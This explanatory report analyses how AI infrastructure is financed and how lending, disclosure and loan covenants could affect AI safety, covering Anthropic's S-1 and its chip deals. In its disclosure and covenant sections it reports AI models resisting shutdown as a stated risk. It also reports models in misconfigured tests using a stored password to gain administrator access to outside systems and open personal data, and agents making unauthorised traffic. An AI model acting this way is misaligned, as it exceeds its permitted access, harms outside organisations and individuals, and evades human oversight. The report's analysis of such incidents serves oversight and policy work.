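The main objection to an AI risk weight is that borrowers would turn to sources other than banks. Hepp estimates that project and data-centre loans and loans to specialist computing companies make up little more than a quarter of AI debt, and banks did not make all of these loans. A rule for banks would therefore not affect most AI debt.

Private credit also limits how much a risk weight can raise the cost of borrowing. With the costs used above, a risk weight of roughly 280–340% would eliminate banks' usual price advantage over private lenders of 150 to 200 basis points on construction loans. If regulators raised the weight further, borrowers who could get private credit would switch to it. This assumes that private lenders have enough money and don't raise their prices when more borrowers arrive. In late 2026 they were becoming choosier about data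 centres, so a higher risk weight would probably have slowed more projects then than a year earlier. It would also have worsened the credit squeeze at a time when regulators normally try to keep banks lending.

Kress disputes that higher requirements drive lending out of banks. Between 2011 and 2016, as American requirements rose, banks' share of credit to households and businesses rose too. This is a fair answer to Bowman's claim about capital requirements in general, but it doesn't settle what would happen to AI loans. A bank can't escape a general requirement by lending to a different industry, and banks' share of all lending can grow even as they pull back from one risky type of loan. The 2013 guidance applied to a single type of loan, as a risk weight on AI loans would, and that lending did move out of banks.

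Banks can also supply the money indirectly. Suppose a private-credit fund lends $10 billion to a data centre, using $4 billion from its investors and $6 billion borrowed from a bank. The American proposals would let the bank apply a 65% weight to its loan if it considers the fund investment grade, so it would need $0.47 billion of capital. If the bank lent the data centre the same $10 billion directly at a 150% weight, it would need $1.8 billion. Large American banks had promised about $95 billion in credit lines to private-credit funds by the end of 2024, according to Federal Reserve figures cited by Simpson Thacher.

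This may improve financial stability, since the fund's investors would lose their $4 billion before the bank lost anything. Kress similarly argues that moving risk from heavily indebted banks to less indebted lenders can benefit society as long as someone supervises those lenders. But a government trying to slow AI would have gained only the higher price the fund charges. It could raise the weight on bank loans to funds that finance AI, but it would then need to know what each fund owned. It would also need rules for insurers, as well as cooperation from other countries, because Japanese and European banks are among the biggest lenders to data centres.

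### Weaker borrowers and a longer boom

Higher capital requirements would most affect the companies with the fewest alternatives to bank loans. A neocloud that borrows at 11% for a project returning 12% would lose about two fifths of its margin if its interest rate rose by 42 basis points. Some neoclouds would cancel projects they could barely afford, and hyperscalers might buy the land, power connections and chips. AI construction would then fall by less than bank lending did, and a few very large companies would own more of the industry's computing power.

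A supporter of the measure could reply that neocloud loans deserve a higher risk weight because they are more likely to default. That is a sound reason for a bank regulator, but default risk is a poor guide for slowing frontier AI because the riskiest borrowers aren't necessarily the ones whose chips train the most capable models.

Safer banks could even prolong the boom. With more capital, they could absorb losses on AI loans and still renew loans to borrowers with sound data centres. Kress says better-capitalised banks lend more, particularly in a crisis. A country that raised capital requirements during a boom might therefore build slightly less AI infrastructure each year but avoid a banking crisis that would have stopped construction for a long time.

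This effect would probably be small if only AI loans carried the higher weight. Suppose banks held all of the roughly $285 billion of project, data-centre and chip loans in Hepp's estimates. Raising the weight from 100% to 150% would require about $17 billion more capital, a fifth of what the American proposals would remove from the largest banks. A general increase in capital requirements would do far more to help banks survive an AI crash, and so to keep money flowing to AI afterwards.

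## Making AI debt and AI safety risks public: the AI Bubble Transparency Act and company filings

American regulators know much less about lending by private-credit funds than about lending by banks, which is one obstacle to a higher risk weight on AI loans. In June 2026 two Democratic senators introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act to get more information about this lending. The bill covers who would lose money if AI companies failed, but it would not make anyone disclose how dangerous AI models are. Securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose those dangers, but only where they matter to investors. Either kind of disclosure could slow AI construction by alarming lenders or speed it up by reassuring them.

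### From two letters to a bill

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, was "increasingly concerned about the collapse of the AI bubble", according to Punchbowl's *House Dems prep AI warning to FSOC* (2025). On 20 November 2025, he and 21 other House Democrats wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators that Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. They asked for a working group on how a rapid fall in AI valuations would affect the financial system, and for a briefing within 90 days.

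The letter (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2025) gives several technical reasons for concern. Companies may be spreading the cost of chips over five or six years when the chips are useful for only one to three. Forecasts of AI revenue also often assume that AI will quickly replace office workers while the price of their work stays the same. But if AI made that work cheaper, AI companies could not charge as much for it.

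FSOC set up an AI working group that December. In January 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and three other senators asked Bessent to have the group formally investigate AI debt. They wanted the Office of Financial Research (OFR), the Treasury office that collects data for FSOC, to make lenders provide figures. In their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, the senators gave Bessent until 13 February to confirm that the investigation had begun.

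But the group's main task, which FSOC recommended in its annual report, was to find "regulatory impediments" that keep financial companies from adopting AI, according to FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking*. IANS's *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system* reports that in early February Bessent told senators that FSOC should encourage companies to reduce risks themselves before it recommended more regulation. FSOC and the Treasury then held four roundtables, which the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026) describes as mostly about how financial companies could use AI.

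Bessent never confirmed an investigation, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). FSOC discussed AI's implications for capital markets at its July meeting, but the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) mentions no investigation of AI debt. Neither letter seems to have received a direct public answer.

### What lenders would report

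Warren and Richard Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Bubble Transparency Act*, would require the data collection that Bessent had not confirmed. Within 180 days of enactment, OFR would have to order banks, insurers, private-credit funds and other financial companies to report their AI-related loans and shares. The bill covers investments in chipmakers, data centres, hyperscalers, neoclouds and model developers. Lenders would report each loan's borrower, amount, interest rate, length and collateral, along with the borrower's revenue, profit and total debt, including off-balance-sheet debt. OFR could exempt banks with less than $10 billion in assets and financial companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure.

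The public would learn much less. Within a year of the bill becoming law, FSOC's chair would have to publish a report on how large and interconnected the exposures are and how a collapse in AI investments could spread. The report would not have to name any lender or borrower. The unredacted data would go only to the chairs and senior minority members of the two congressional committees that oversee finance.

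FSOC would also have to recommend ways to reduce the risks. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a regulator that receives such a recommendation must adopt it, adopt something similar, or explain within 90 days why it won't. The bill could therefore lead to higher capital requirements, but it would not impose them.

The Federal Reserve already publishes some of these figures. According to Mint, it reported in November 2026 that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, computing-finance vehicles and utilities. The bill would also cover lenders other than banks, as well as indirect exposure, such as a bank's loan to a fund that lends to a neocloud.

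The report's total would overstate how much investors had lent for AI if it counted the whole of an Amazon bond, which also pays for warehouses. The bill also requires only one report, which would soon be out of date because AI debt is growing so fast.

By late September the bill had only one cosponsor, Blumenthal, and no roll-call vote, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Bubble Transparency Act*. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic shares slip 5% after record $107.3 billion IPO* describes the November midterm elections as a Democratic sweep, so the bill could have better prospects if its sponsors reintroduced it. It would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

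### When a safety risk matters to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1, that describes the material risks of buying them. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size:

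expected cost = probability × cost to the company

Suppose an AI accident has a 2% chance of happening and would do $100 billion of damage. If the developer had to pay for all of it, its expected cost would be $2 billion, which most investors would want to know about. If it had to pay only $1 billion and other people bore the rest, its expected cost would be $20 million, which hardly matters to a company with tens of billions in revenue. A near miss that cost the developer nothing may not be material, even if safety researchers could learn more from it than from an expensive lawsuit.

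The risk of extinction fits this test especially badly. The blogger Zvi remarks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares would perform the same as its bonds if its AI killed everyone. Investors can't protect themselves from that outcome by buying something else, so disclosing the risk gives them little financial reason to pay less for the shares. Some might refuse to buy on moral grounds, but others could buy the shares instead.

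Whether a company must disclose something also depends on its size. A month's delay to a new model could be important to Anthropic's investors but immaterial to those of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind and earns most of its money from advertising. The law could therefore require one developer to disclose a delay and let another keep the same delay private. A rule that required safety disclosures whether or not they mattered to investors would invite the objections that opponents raised against the US climate disclosure rule.

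### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its S-1 public in late October 2026. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages cover risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist shutdown. It also warned that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect.

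The length of this list is weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out something material, which gives companies a reason to disclose so much. Zvi thinks Anthropic played down the danger and treated most problems in controlling AI as ordinary business risks.

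The filing gives more detail about past events. Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training (the first and longest stage of training) for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* also reports that four models reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error left the test environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and opened an individual's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of the riskier training.

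Securities law encourages this kind of detail. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, a federal appeals court ruled that investors could sue a company for describing a problem as a hypothetical risk when it had already occurred. The test failures in the filing seem to overlap with incidents Anthropic had announced earlier, although NDTV calls them "previously undisclosed". Anadolu Agency reported in July that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The filing may therefore have done more to add detail and reach a new audience than to reveal new incidents.

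Anthropic also disclosed about $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Zvi quotes. Of this, it owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports agreements with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion, though it is unclear whether the $450 billion already includes them. Zvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* puts them at about $900 billion.

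Once all the capacity is available, the SpaceXAI agreements will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That is nearly half of its annualised revenue of $81 billion in October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, because its costs are largely fixed while its revenue depends on how much customers use its models.

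These commitments also make safety pauses expensive. If Anthropic paused training, it would still owe the money, though it could use some of the idle chips to serve customers. It told investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Investors who read this might press the company to pause less often, which is the opposite of what supporters of safety disclosure want. Investors can't force the company to do so for now, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

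The warnings did not prevent a record offering. Investors wanted seven times as many shares as were available. Anthropic listed on 19 November at $83 a share, and the price closed at $97.17 that day and $88.30 the next. The public offering and a private sale to large companies raised $119.5 billion, some of which went to existing shareholders, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*. The second-day fall is poor evidence that investors had become worried about safety, because the Nasdaq 100 fell 5.6% that day. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, so investors have no comparable public filing from it.

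### How disclosure changes the price of credit

To cover expected losses, lenders must charge at least about p × L a year, where p is the chance that the borrower defaults that year and L is the share of the loan the lender would then lose. Suppose lenders lose half of the loan in a default, and half of AI borrowers have a 1% yearly chance of default while the other half have a 7% chance. Lenders who cannot tell the two groups apart have to charge everyone the average, which is about 2% of the loan a year.

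| Borrower | Charge when lenders can't tell them apart | Charge when they can |
|---|---|---|
| Safer half | 200 basis points | 50 basis points |
| Riskier half | 200 basis points | 350 basis points |

With better information, the riskier borrowers pay 150 basis points more, and some cancel projects that were barely profitable. The safer borrowers pay 150 basis points less and may build more. Total construction could rise or fall, depending on which group responds more strongly to the change in interest rates.

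The bill's public report could not sort borrowers like this unless it named them. It would mainly change lenders' view of the whole market. Suppose ten lenders have each lent $2 billion against rent from the same tenant, and none knows about the others. A report that revealed such overlaps could lead many lenders to raise their rates or withdraw at once. Lenders could lower their rates if the report revealed smaller overlaps than they had feared.

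Disclosure would therefore be more likely to slow building during a boom, when lenders are complacent, than during a credit squeeze like the one in late 2026, when many lenders were already charging for risks they could not see. Warren and Blumenthal want to prevent a financial crisis, not to slow AI. If their bill succeeded, AI companies might find it easier to keep borrowing through a downturn.

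Managers may also change what they do once they have to report it. A company might avoid off-balance-sheet deals that would look bad, even if this meant postponing a data centre. A developer that had to report safety failures might work harder to prevent them, or it might run fewer tests and so find fewer.

### Safety records in mining companies' reports

American mining provides the closest test of whether safety disclosure in financial reports changes conduct. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include safety violations, proposed fines and deaths at their mines in those reports, and to announce the most serious safety orders within days.

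The federal mine-safety agency was already publishing the same records on its website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, by Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017), could therefore separate the effect of putting the records in financial reports from the effect of making them public. The paper measures how safety changed after 2010 at mines whose owners had to comply, then subtracts the change at mines whose owners did not have to. This removes the effect of anything that changed safety equally in both groups, such as stricter inspections everywhere.

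Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that owners gave up a little output for safety. The study also found signs that pressure from the stock market contributed. If the result carries over to AI, Anthropic's disclosure of already known incidents in its S-1 could matter, because shareholders and directors may pay more attention to them there.

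The effect on speed was very small. A developer that lost 0.9% of its computing power would fall less than three days behind at OpenAI's recent rate of growth. The study is therefore better evidence that disclosure can improve an industry's safety than that it can slow the industry down.

The comparison between mines may also overstate the effect of the rule. Upper Big Branch's owner was a listed company, and the disaster could have led other listed owners to improve safety even without new reporting requirements.

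Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and apply the same rules to all of them, so a mine owner can't improve its record by looking for fewer problems. AI developers, by contrast, find many of their own incidents and decide how to describe them, so the developer that looks most carefully could report the most incidents and appear the most dangerous. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to Zvi. The evaluators' findings could serve the same purpose as the inspectors' records, but investors could compare developers only if evaluators at every company counted incidents in the same way.

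## Lenders and investors who ask about AI safety

Lenders and investors can ask about a developer's safety before they hand over money, without waiting for a public filing, and they can write safety conditions into the contract. Few seem to do so, and most lenders in the biggest frontier AI financings have little reason to start. A loan contract could include a workable safety condition, but the condition would do more to bring in outside auditors than to slow the developer down.

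### Who asks now

Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension-fund trustee, argues in Institutional Investor that hardly anyone asks private fund managers whether their checks on an AI company covered safety. A pension fund that invests through one learns only what the manager chooses to share. Many large investors do ask companies about bias, privacy and accountability in AI. Calvello thinks they overlook a separate risk, that a model will behave in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed.

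Calvello wants investors to ask what controls a company has, who outside the company can verify them, and how quickly the fund would hear of a failure. They should also ask whether anyone has the authority to halt deployment and has ever used it. He warns that trustees who never ask may be breaching their legal duty to savers. He cites no survey, and private investors rarely publish their questions, so some may be asking without outsiders knowing.

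A few investors do consider AI safety. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has told companies since 2023 that it expects their boards to be accountable for how they use AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. But Anthropic's May 2026 round raised $65 billion, according to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, so an investor of Tallinn's size would now have little influence.

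Shareholders of listed companies have put questions about AI to a vote:

| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 17% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI and misinformation | About 18% |
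| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where AI training data comes from | About 36% |

Such votes are advisory, so even a majority would not have bound the board. The Meta result understates support among ordinary shareholders, because Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes. If he voted against the proposal, more than 40% of the other votes were in favour. But none of the five proposals was mainly about whether the company could keep control of its most capable models.

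Anthropic's shareholders have even less say. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four of the company's seven founders, acting together, can decide any ordinary matter. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that strategic partners mostly hold a class of shares with no votes except where the law requires them. A lender with a well-drafted contract could therefore have more power over the company than an investor with billions of dollars of its shares.

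No publicly known loan to a frontier developer contains a safety condition, although most of these contracts are private. The closest thing is legal advice in *Lenders Beware* (2026), a National Law Review article in which the law firm Goulston & Storrs suggests that lenders to AI-dependent companies consider requiring internal controls and reports of serious model failures. The firm is concerned about repayment and doesn't expect such clauses to become standard soon.

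### The chip financing for Anthropic

The $35 billion chip deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged in June 2026 shows why lenders may not ask about AI safety. The borrower is the special-purpose vehicle that leases the chips to Anthropic. Atlas SP, a part of Apollo, provided the vehicle's equity and so effectively owns it. The chips go to sites run by the cloud company Fluidstack and will give Anthropic another gigawatt of computing capacity, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*.

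Quartz (2026) and 董 give the terms of each layer:

| Layer | Amount | Yearly return | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes, sold to banks | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above Treasuries | Yes |
| A2 notes, sold to insurers and other institutions | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Atlas SP's equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

Broadcom would cover whatever the A1 and A2 lenders were still owed after a default and a sale of the chips. Broadcom (2026) told its shareholders that its exposure grows as the equipment is installed, shrinks as the customer pays, and cannot exceed $29 billion. This probably explains why the limit is slightly below the $30 billion of guaranteed notes. Broadcom can also take over the lease, which would keep the chips running.

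Suppose poor safety practices raised Anthropic's chance of default from 2% to 4% a year, for example because an accident could cost it most of its customers. Suppose also that the chips would then sell for $18 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would be $12 billion short and the B lenders would get nothing. If Broadcom failed to pay in one such case out of 20, the extra risk would cost each party the following:

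| Who bears the loss | Extra expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| A1 and A2 lenders, if they had no guarantee | $240 million |
| A1 and A2 lenders, with the guarantee | $12 million |
| Broadcom | $228 million |
| B lenders | $90 million |

An insurer with $500 million of A2 notes would lose an extra $200,000 a year on average, which might not pay for one specialist to study Anthropic's models. The one-in-20 figure may be too optimistic, because a slump in AI could hurt Broadcom and Anthropic at the same time. But even if Broadcom failed in a quarter of such cases, three quarters of the guaranteed lenders' interest in safety would still have passed to Broadcom.

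Apollo (2026) lists eight banks, four law firms and an accounting firm that worked on the deal, but nobody who assessed Anthropic's models. A press release might leave out such a check, so this is only weak evidence that there wasn't one. Commercial advice to investors has the same gap. Hepp's Chicago Booth article recommends five questions about AI debt, all concerning repayment, such as who supplies the cash and whether a customer can cancel. He also finds that losses would fall first on private-credit funds, and through them on pension plans and endowments, the investors Calvello wants to see asking more questions.

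Broadcom has the strongest financial reason to ask about Anthropic's safety, and its exposure is growing. In October 2026 Blackstone and three banks agreed to provide another $63 billion to finance Broadcom chips for Anthropic, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). About $43.5 billion of it is senior debt, which Broadcom again supports. If the new guarantee covered all of that debt, Broadcom could owe up to $72.5 billion across the two deals, which is more than its own debt of $66.7 billion in May. The rating agency Moody's warned that several such deals in quick succession would increase the risk to Broadcom.

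But Broadcom also needs Anthropic's orders. By May, Broadcom had committed to buy about $128 billion of goods and services over the next two and a half years, mostly inventory for building its products. It would hesitate to impose a condition that could stop a major customer from taking delivery.

Other chip and data-centre deals have similar guarantees. Meta has promised up to $28 billion to the investors in its Hyperion data centre if the site loses too much value, and Google guarantees some of Fluidstack's leases, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026). The law firm expects disputes over guarantees that fail to pay out when lenders need them. That gives lenders a reason to study the wording of a guarantee, but still no reason to study the developer's safety.

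### A model safety covenant

Suppose lenders agree to provide $10 billion, in five instalments of $2 billion, for chips that a frontier developer will lease. A safety promise in the loan contract alone would bind only the company set up to borrow the money. The developer would have to make the promise in its lease, and the loan contract would let the lenders act if the developer broke that promise.

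The covenant first needs a trigger that an outsider can observe. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" would leave the parties arguing about what it meant. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that a checkable answer about control must include a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested. A covenant could meet that standard with two triggers:

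- An outside auditor has not completed the yearly safety audit within 30 days of its due date, or the developer has refused the agreed access.
- A model has gained unauthorised access to a computer system outside the company, or someone has stolen a frontier model.

An independent auditor must then verify what happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a checker should be neither paid by nor answerable to the organisation it checks. The lenders could hire the auditor and recover the fee through the interest rate. An audit costing $10 million a year would add ten basis points to the rate on a $10 billion loan. The auditor would tell the lenders only whether a trigger had occurred and whether the developer had fixed the problem, so the lenders would need no technical expertise and the developer could keep its secrets.

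A cure period gives the developer time to fix a problem before the lenders can act. The developer might have 60 days to complete a late audit and 90 days to repair the weakness behind an incident. The period should start when the developer first has evidence of the incident, even if it doesn't yet understand that evidence. If the period started only once the developer understood the incident, the developer would benefit from investigating slowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July.

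The penalty for missing the deadline has to be large enough to matter but small enough that lenders would be willing to impose it. An extra 50 basis points of interest would cost the developer $50 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every five and a half hours in October. Demanding the whole $10 billion back could bankrupt a weaker developer, and the lenders would probably lease the chips to somebody else.

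Withholding the next instalment is a better middle course. The lenders would not have to seize the chips the developer already had, but the developer would have to wait for the next $2 billion worth, about 6% of Anthropic's $35 billion financing for a gigawatt. This would suit a deal like Anthropic's, which pays out over several years, but it would not have worked for SpaceX's chip deal, whose investors paid in full at the start.

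### Ways the covenant could fail

The auditor could raise a false alarm. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of seriously losing control of a model. The audit catches 80% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 10% of the years when nothing is wrong. It would sound an alarm in 13.5% of all years, and only 30% of the alarms would be real. If a second auditor had to confirm each alarm, and the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated, 77% of confirmed alarms would be real, but the auditors would miss 36% of real failures instead of 20%. It is much harder to be wrong about whether a developer missed a deadline, so a missed deadline is the safer trigger to start with.

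A developer could also hide an incident. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on another company in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents of unauthorised access, then a fourth. According to Institutional Investor, two of the first three organisations affected didn't know about the incidents until Anthropic told them. A covenant that penalised every incident would have given Anthropic a financial reason not to search.

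If reporting an incident costs a developer $50 million and a hidden incident has a one-in-five chance of coming to light, hiding it is cheaper on average unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $250 million. The covenant should therefore let a developer that reports an incident promptly use the full cure period at no cost. Lenders would withhold money at once only if the developer had hidden something. The audit should also check how much testing the developer does, so that it can't avoid having incidents to report by testing less.

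Even if the alarm is real and public, the lenders may ignore it. Lenders often waive a breach in return for a fee, and those holding more than half of a loan can usually decide for the rest. A fee of ten basis points on $10 billion would earn the lenders $10 million for letting the developer continue. The contract could require the auditor's consent to any waiver, but lenders may be reluctant to give an outsider that power over their own loan.

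The most fundamental problem is that lenders want their money back quickly, which can conflict with safety. Anthropic, for example, would still owe most of its computing bills during a pause. A lender that gained new rights after a breach might push the company to release a product sooner, or to make repayments with money it would have spent on safety. The covenant could prevent some of this by letting lenders withhold new money but do nothing else.

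Developers may also refuse the condition. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to Zvi, so it could turn down a $10 billion loan with unwelcome terms. A neocloud that needs the money has less choice, but it can't promise audits of its customers' models. It would have to put the condition into its contracts with developers, who could rent from another provider.

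### Evidence from other loans

In ordinary lending, breaching a loan covenant reduces a company's investment. Sudheer Chava and Michael Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, studied American companies whose loans required them to keep a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. They compared companies just below a threshold with otherwise very similar companies just above it. Lenders to the companies below the threshold had gained the right to demand repayment.

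Investment at the companies in breach fell by about 1% of their capital per quarter, or roughly 13% of what they had been investing. Few lenders have to demand repayment to get this result, because the threat of doing so gives them influence over managers. The fall was concentrated among companies whose lenders had more reason to worry that managers would waste money or withhold information.

If a safety breach reduced a frontier developer's computing power by the same 13%, the developer would fall about five weeks behind at OpenAI's recent rate of growth. The real effect would probably be smaller, because lenders restrain a company in financial trouble when its spending endangers their loan. A profitable developer with a safety problem may still be a good credit risk, and its lenders might want it to keep building.

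Greg Nini, David Smith and Amir Sufi (2009), in *Creditor Control Rights and Firm Investment Policy*, examined 3,720 loan agreements between banks and listed American companies and found that 32% explicitly limited capital spending, which includes construction and equipment. A loan term that stops an AI developer from buying more chips until it passes a safety audit would therefore be a new use of a familiar kind of clause.

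The Equator Principles are the closest precedent for lenders agreeing on a standard that protects people other than themselves. Ten banks launched them in 2003 to manage the environmental and social harm from projects such as dams, mines and pipelines, and more than 120 financial institutions have since signed. They apply to project finance for projects costing at least $10 million. Banks sort projects by risk, and the riskiest need independent review and monitoring. Borrowers promise in the loan contract to follow a plan for limiting harm. If they break that promise and don't fix the problem within an agreed period, the banks may use their remedies under the contract.

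The model covenant has the same parts, so its design is not unusual. But the principles leave enforcement to the banks, and the Dakota Access oil pipeline shows how little that can achieve. Seventeen banks, most of them signatories, lent $2.5 billion for the project despite opposition from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe, which feared for its water supply. In March 2017 the Dutch bank ING sold its $120 million share of the loan, but the project had already received the money, and the pipeline opened that June.

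Support among American banks has also weakened. JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo left the Equator Principles in 2024, when banks were also leaving climate alliances. All four had a role in Anthropic's June financing. Staying would have made little difference to AI safety, because the principles cover a data centre's effects on its surroundings, such as water use, not the models that run inside it. For projects in the United States, the principles also rely mostly on compliance with local law.

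### Losses to lenders and harm to others

Supporters of safety conditions can point out that lenders can set terms for companies that the law does not reach. OpenAI has no public prospectus, but a lender can still demand an audit before signing a contract. A contract can also bind a developer and lenders in different countries, and it doesn't need a majority in Congress. Rosenbacke and colleagues see contracts as a step between voluntary publication and law. They looked at 50 older ways of controlling dangerous or powerful activities and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for others. By this reasoning, one large lender could start by asking for an audit, and others could copy its contract.

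The main objection is that lenders price in their own losses and ignore harm to others. A lender with $10 billion at stake can lose at most $10 billion, even if an accident does $1 trillion of damage. It may lose nothing if the developer survives and keeps repaying its debt. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that capital could price the risk but "more often prices the speed".

Legal liability can narrow this gap by making the developer pay for more of the damage. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the nuclear industry which found that insurers, rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on how well they manage risk, not only on whether they meet the legal minimum. Judges, lawyers and insurers told the nuclear researchers that good records of risk management could make it easier to get insurance and finance. These were professional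 opinions, not measurements of what operators paid for their loans.

Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could cause damage so large that no insurer would cover it. A lender would have good reason to guard against a $50 billion accident, which a large developer might barely survive, but no greater reason to guard against a $5 trillion one, because the developer would be bankrupt well before that point.

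A pension fund has a broader interest than a specialist lender because it owns a little of almost everything. Suppose a $100 billion fund has $5 billion in AI developers, and an accident halves the value of that stake and cuts the value of its other investments by 10%. The fund loses $2.5 billion on AI developers and $9.5 billion on the rest. It would therefore gain from safer AI even if safety made its AI shares less profitable. But one fund would change little by asking about safety unless other investors asked too, and each fund would rather let another pay for the work. Pension funds could share the cost by hiring one auditor together and lending only to vehicles whose leases contain the covenant.

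## What climate finance shows about steering money away from an industry

Investors can go further than requiring a safety audit and refuse to fund an industry. For more than a decade, climate campaigners have asked pension funds, banks and central banks to stop funding fossil-fuel companies. This is the largest attempt so far to slow an industry through its funding. Selling shares seems to have achieved almost nothing. Banks that stopped financing coal made it harder for coal companies to borrow, and some power plants closed earlier as a result. But banks' broader climate promises brought no extra cut in emissions from the companies that lost the most credit, and the banks' main climate alliance lasted four and a half years.

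### Selling shares

When a pension fund sells its shares in an oil company, another investor buys them. The company loses no cash, because it sold those shares long ago. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale could still change what the company does. The new owners could press it to pollute less, but they probably care less about pollution than the owners who sold. Or the share price could fall, which would raise the company's cost of capital, the return investors expect for putting money into it.

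Suppose a share costs $100 and investors expect it to earn them $8 a year, a return of 8%. If the price drops to $80, a buyer earns 10%, and the company can attract new money only for projects expected to return about as much. But the price will stay at $80 only if the remaining buyers insist on 10%, because buyers satisfied with 8% would bid it back up to $100.

The remaining buyers have one good reason to demand more, which is that they end up owning too much of one kind of company. Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the effect from the share of investors' money that avoids "dirty" companies, the share of companies that are dirty, and how closely dirty and clean shares move together. A simple formula with similar inputs is

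Δ = k × d × s / (1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

Here Δ is the rise in the cost of capital, k is the extra return investors demand for owning shares instead of safe bonds, d is the fraction of the market made up of dirty companies, s is the fraction of money held by investors who avoid them, and ρ is the correlation between dirty and clean shares. If dirty and clean shares always moved together, ρ would be 1 and Δ would be zero, because buyers could swap one for the other without taking on more risk.

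In the United States, socially conscious investors own less than 2% of the stock market by Berk and van Binsbergen's count, and they avoid about a quarter of companies. The correlation is very high. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that divestment changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or $440,000 a year on $10 billion. The simple formula gives almost the same answer if k is 6% and ρ is 0.93, and it shows how many investors would have to join in:

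| Share of money that avoids dirty companies | Rise in their cost of capital |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 basis points |
| 20% | 5 basis points |
| 50% | 20 basis points |
| 80% | 81 basis points |

Berk and van Binsbergen also think socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk says that even a trade group's estimate of ethical investing, which he considers too high, implies a difference of only 8 basis points in the cost of capital. Share prices hardly changed when companies joined or left the index that the largest social index fund follows, which supports the calculation.

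Other researchers have found that investors demand noticeably higher returns from companies with high emissions. But the extra return may compensate investors for the risk of future climate laws, and it would then exist even if nobody had sold shares on principle.

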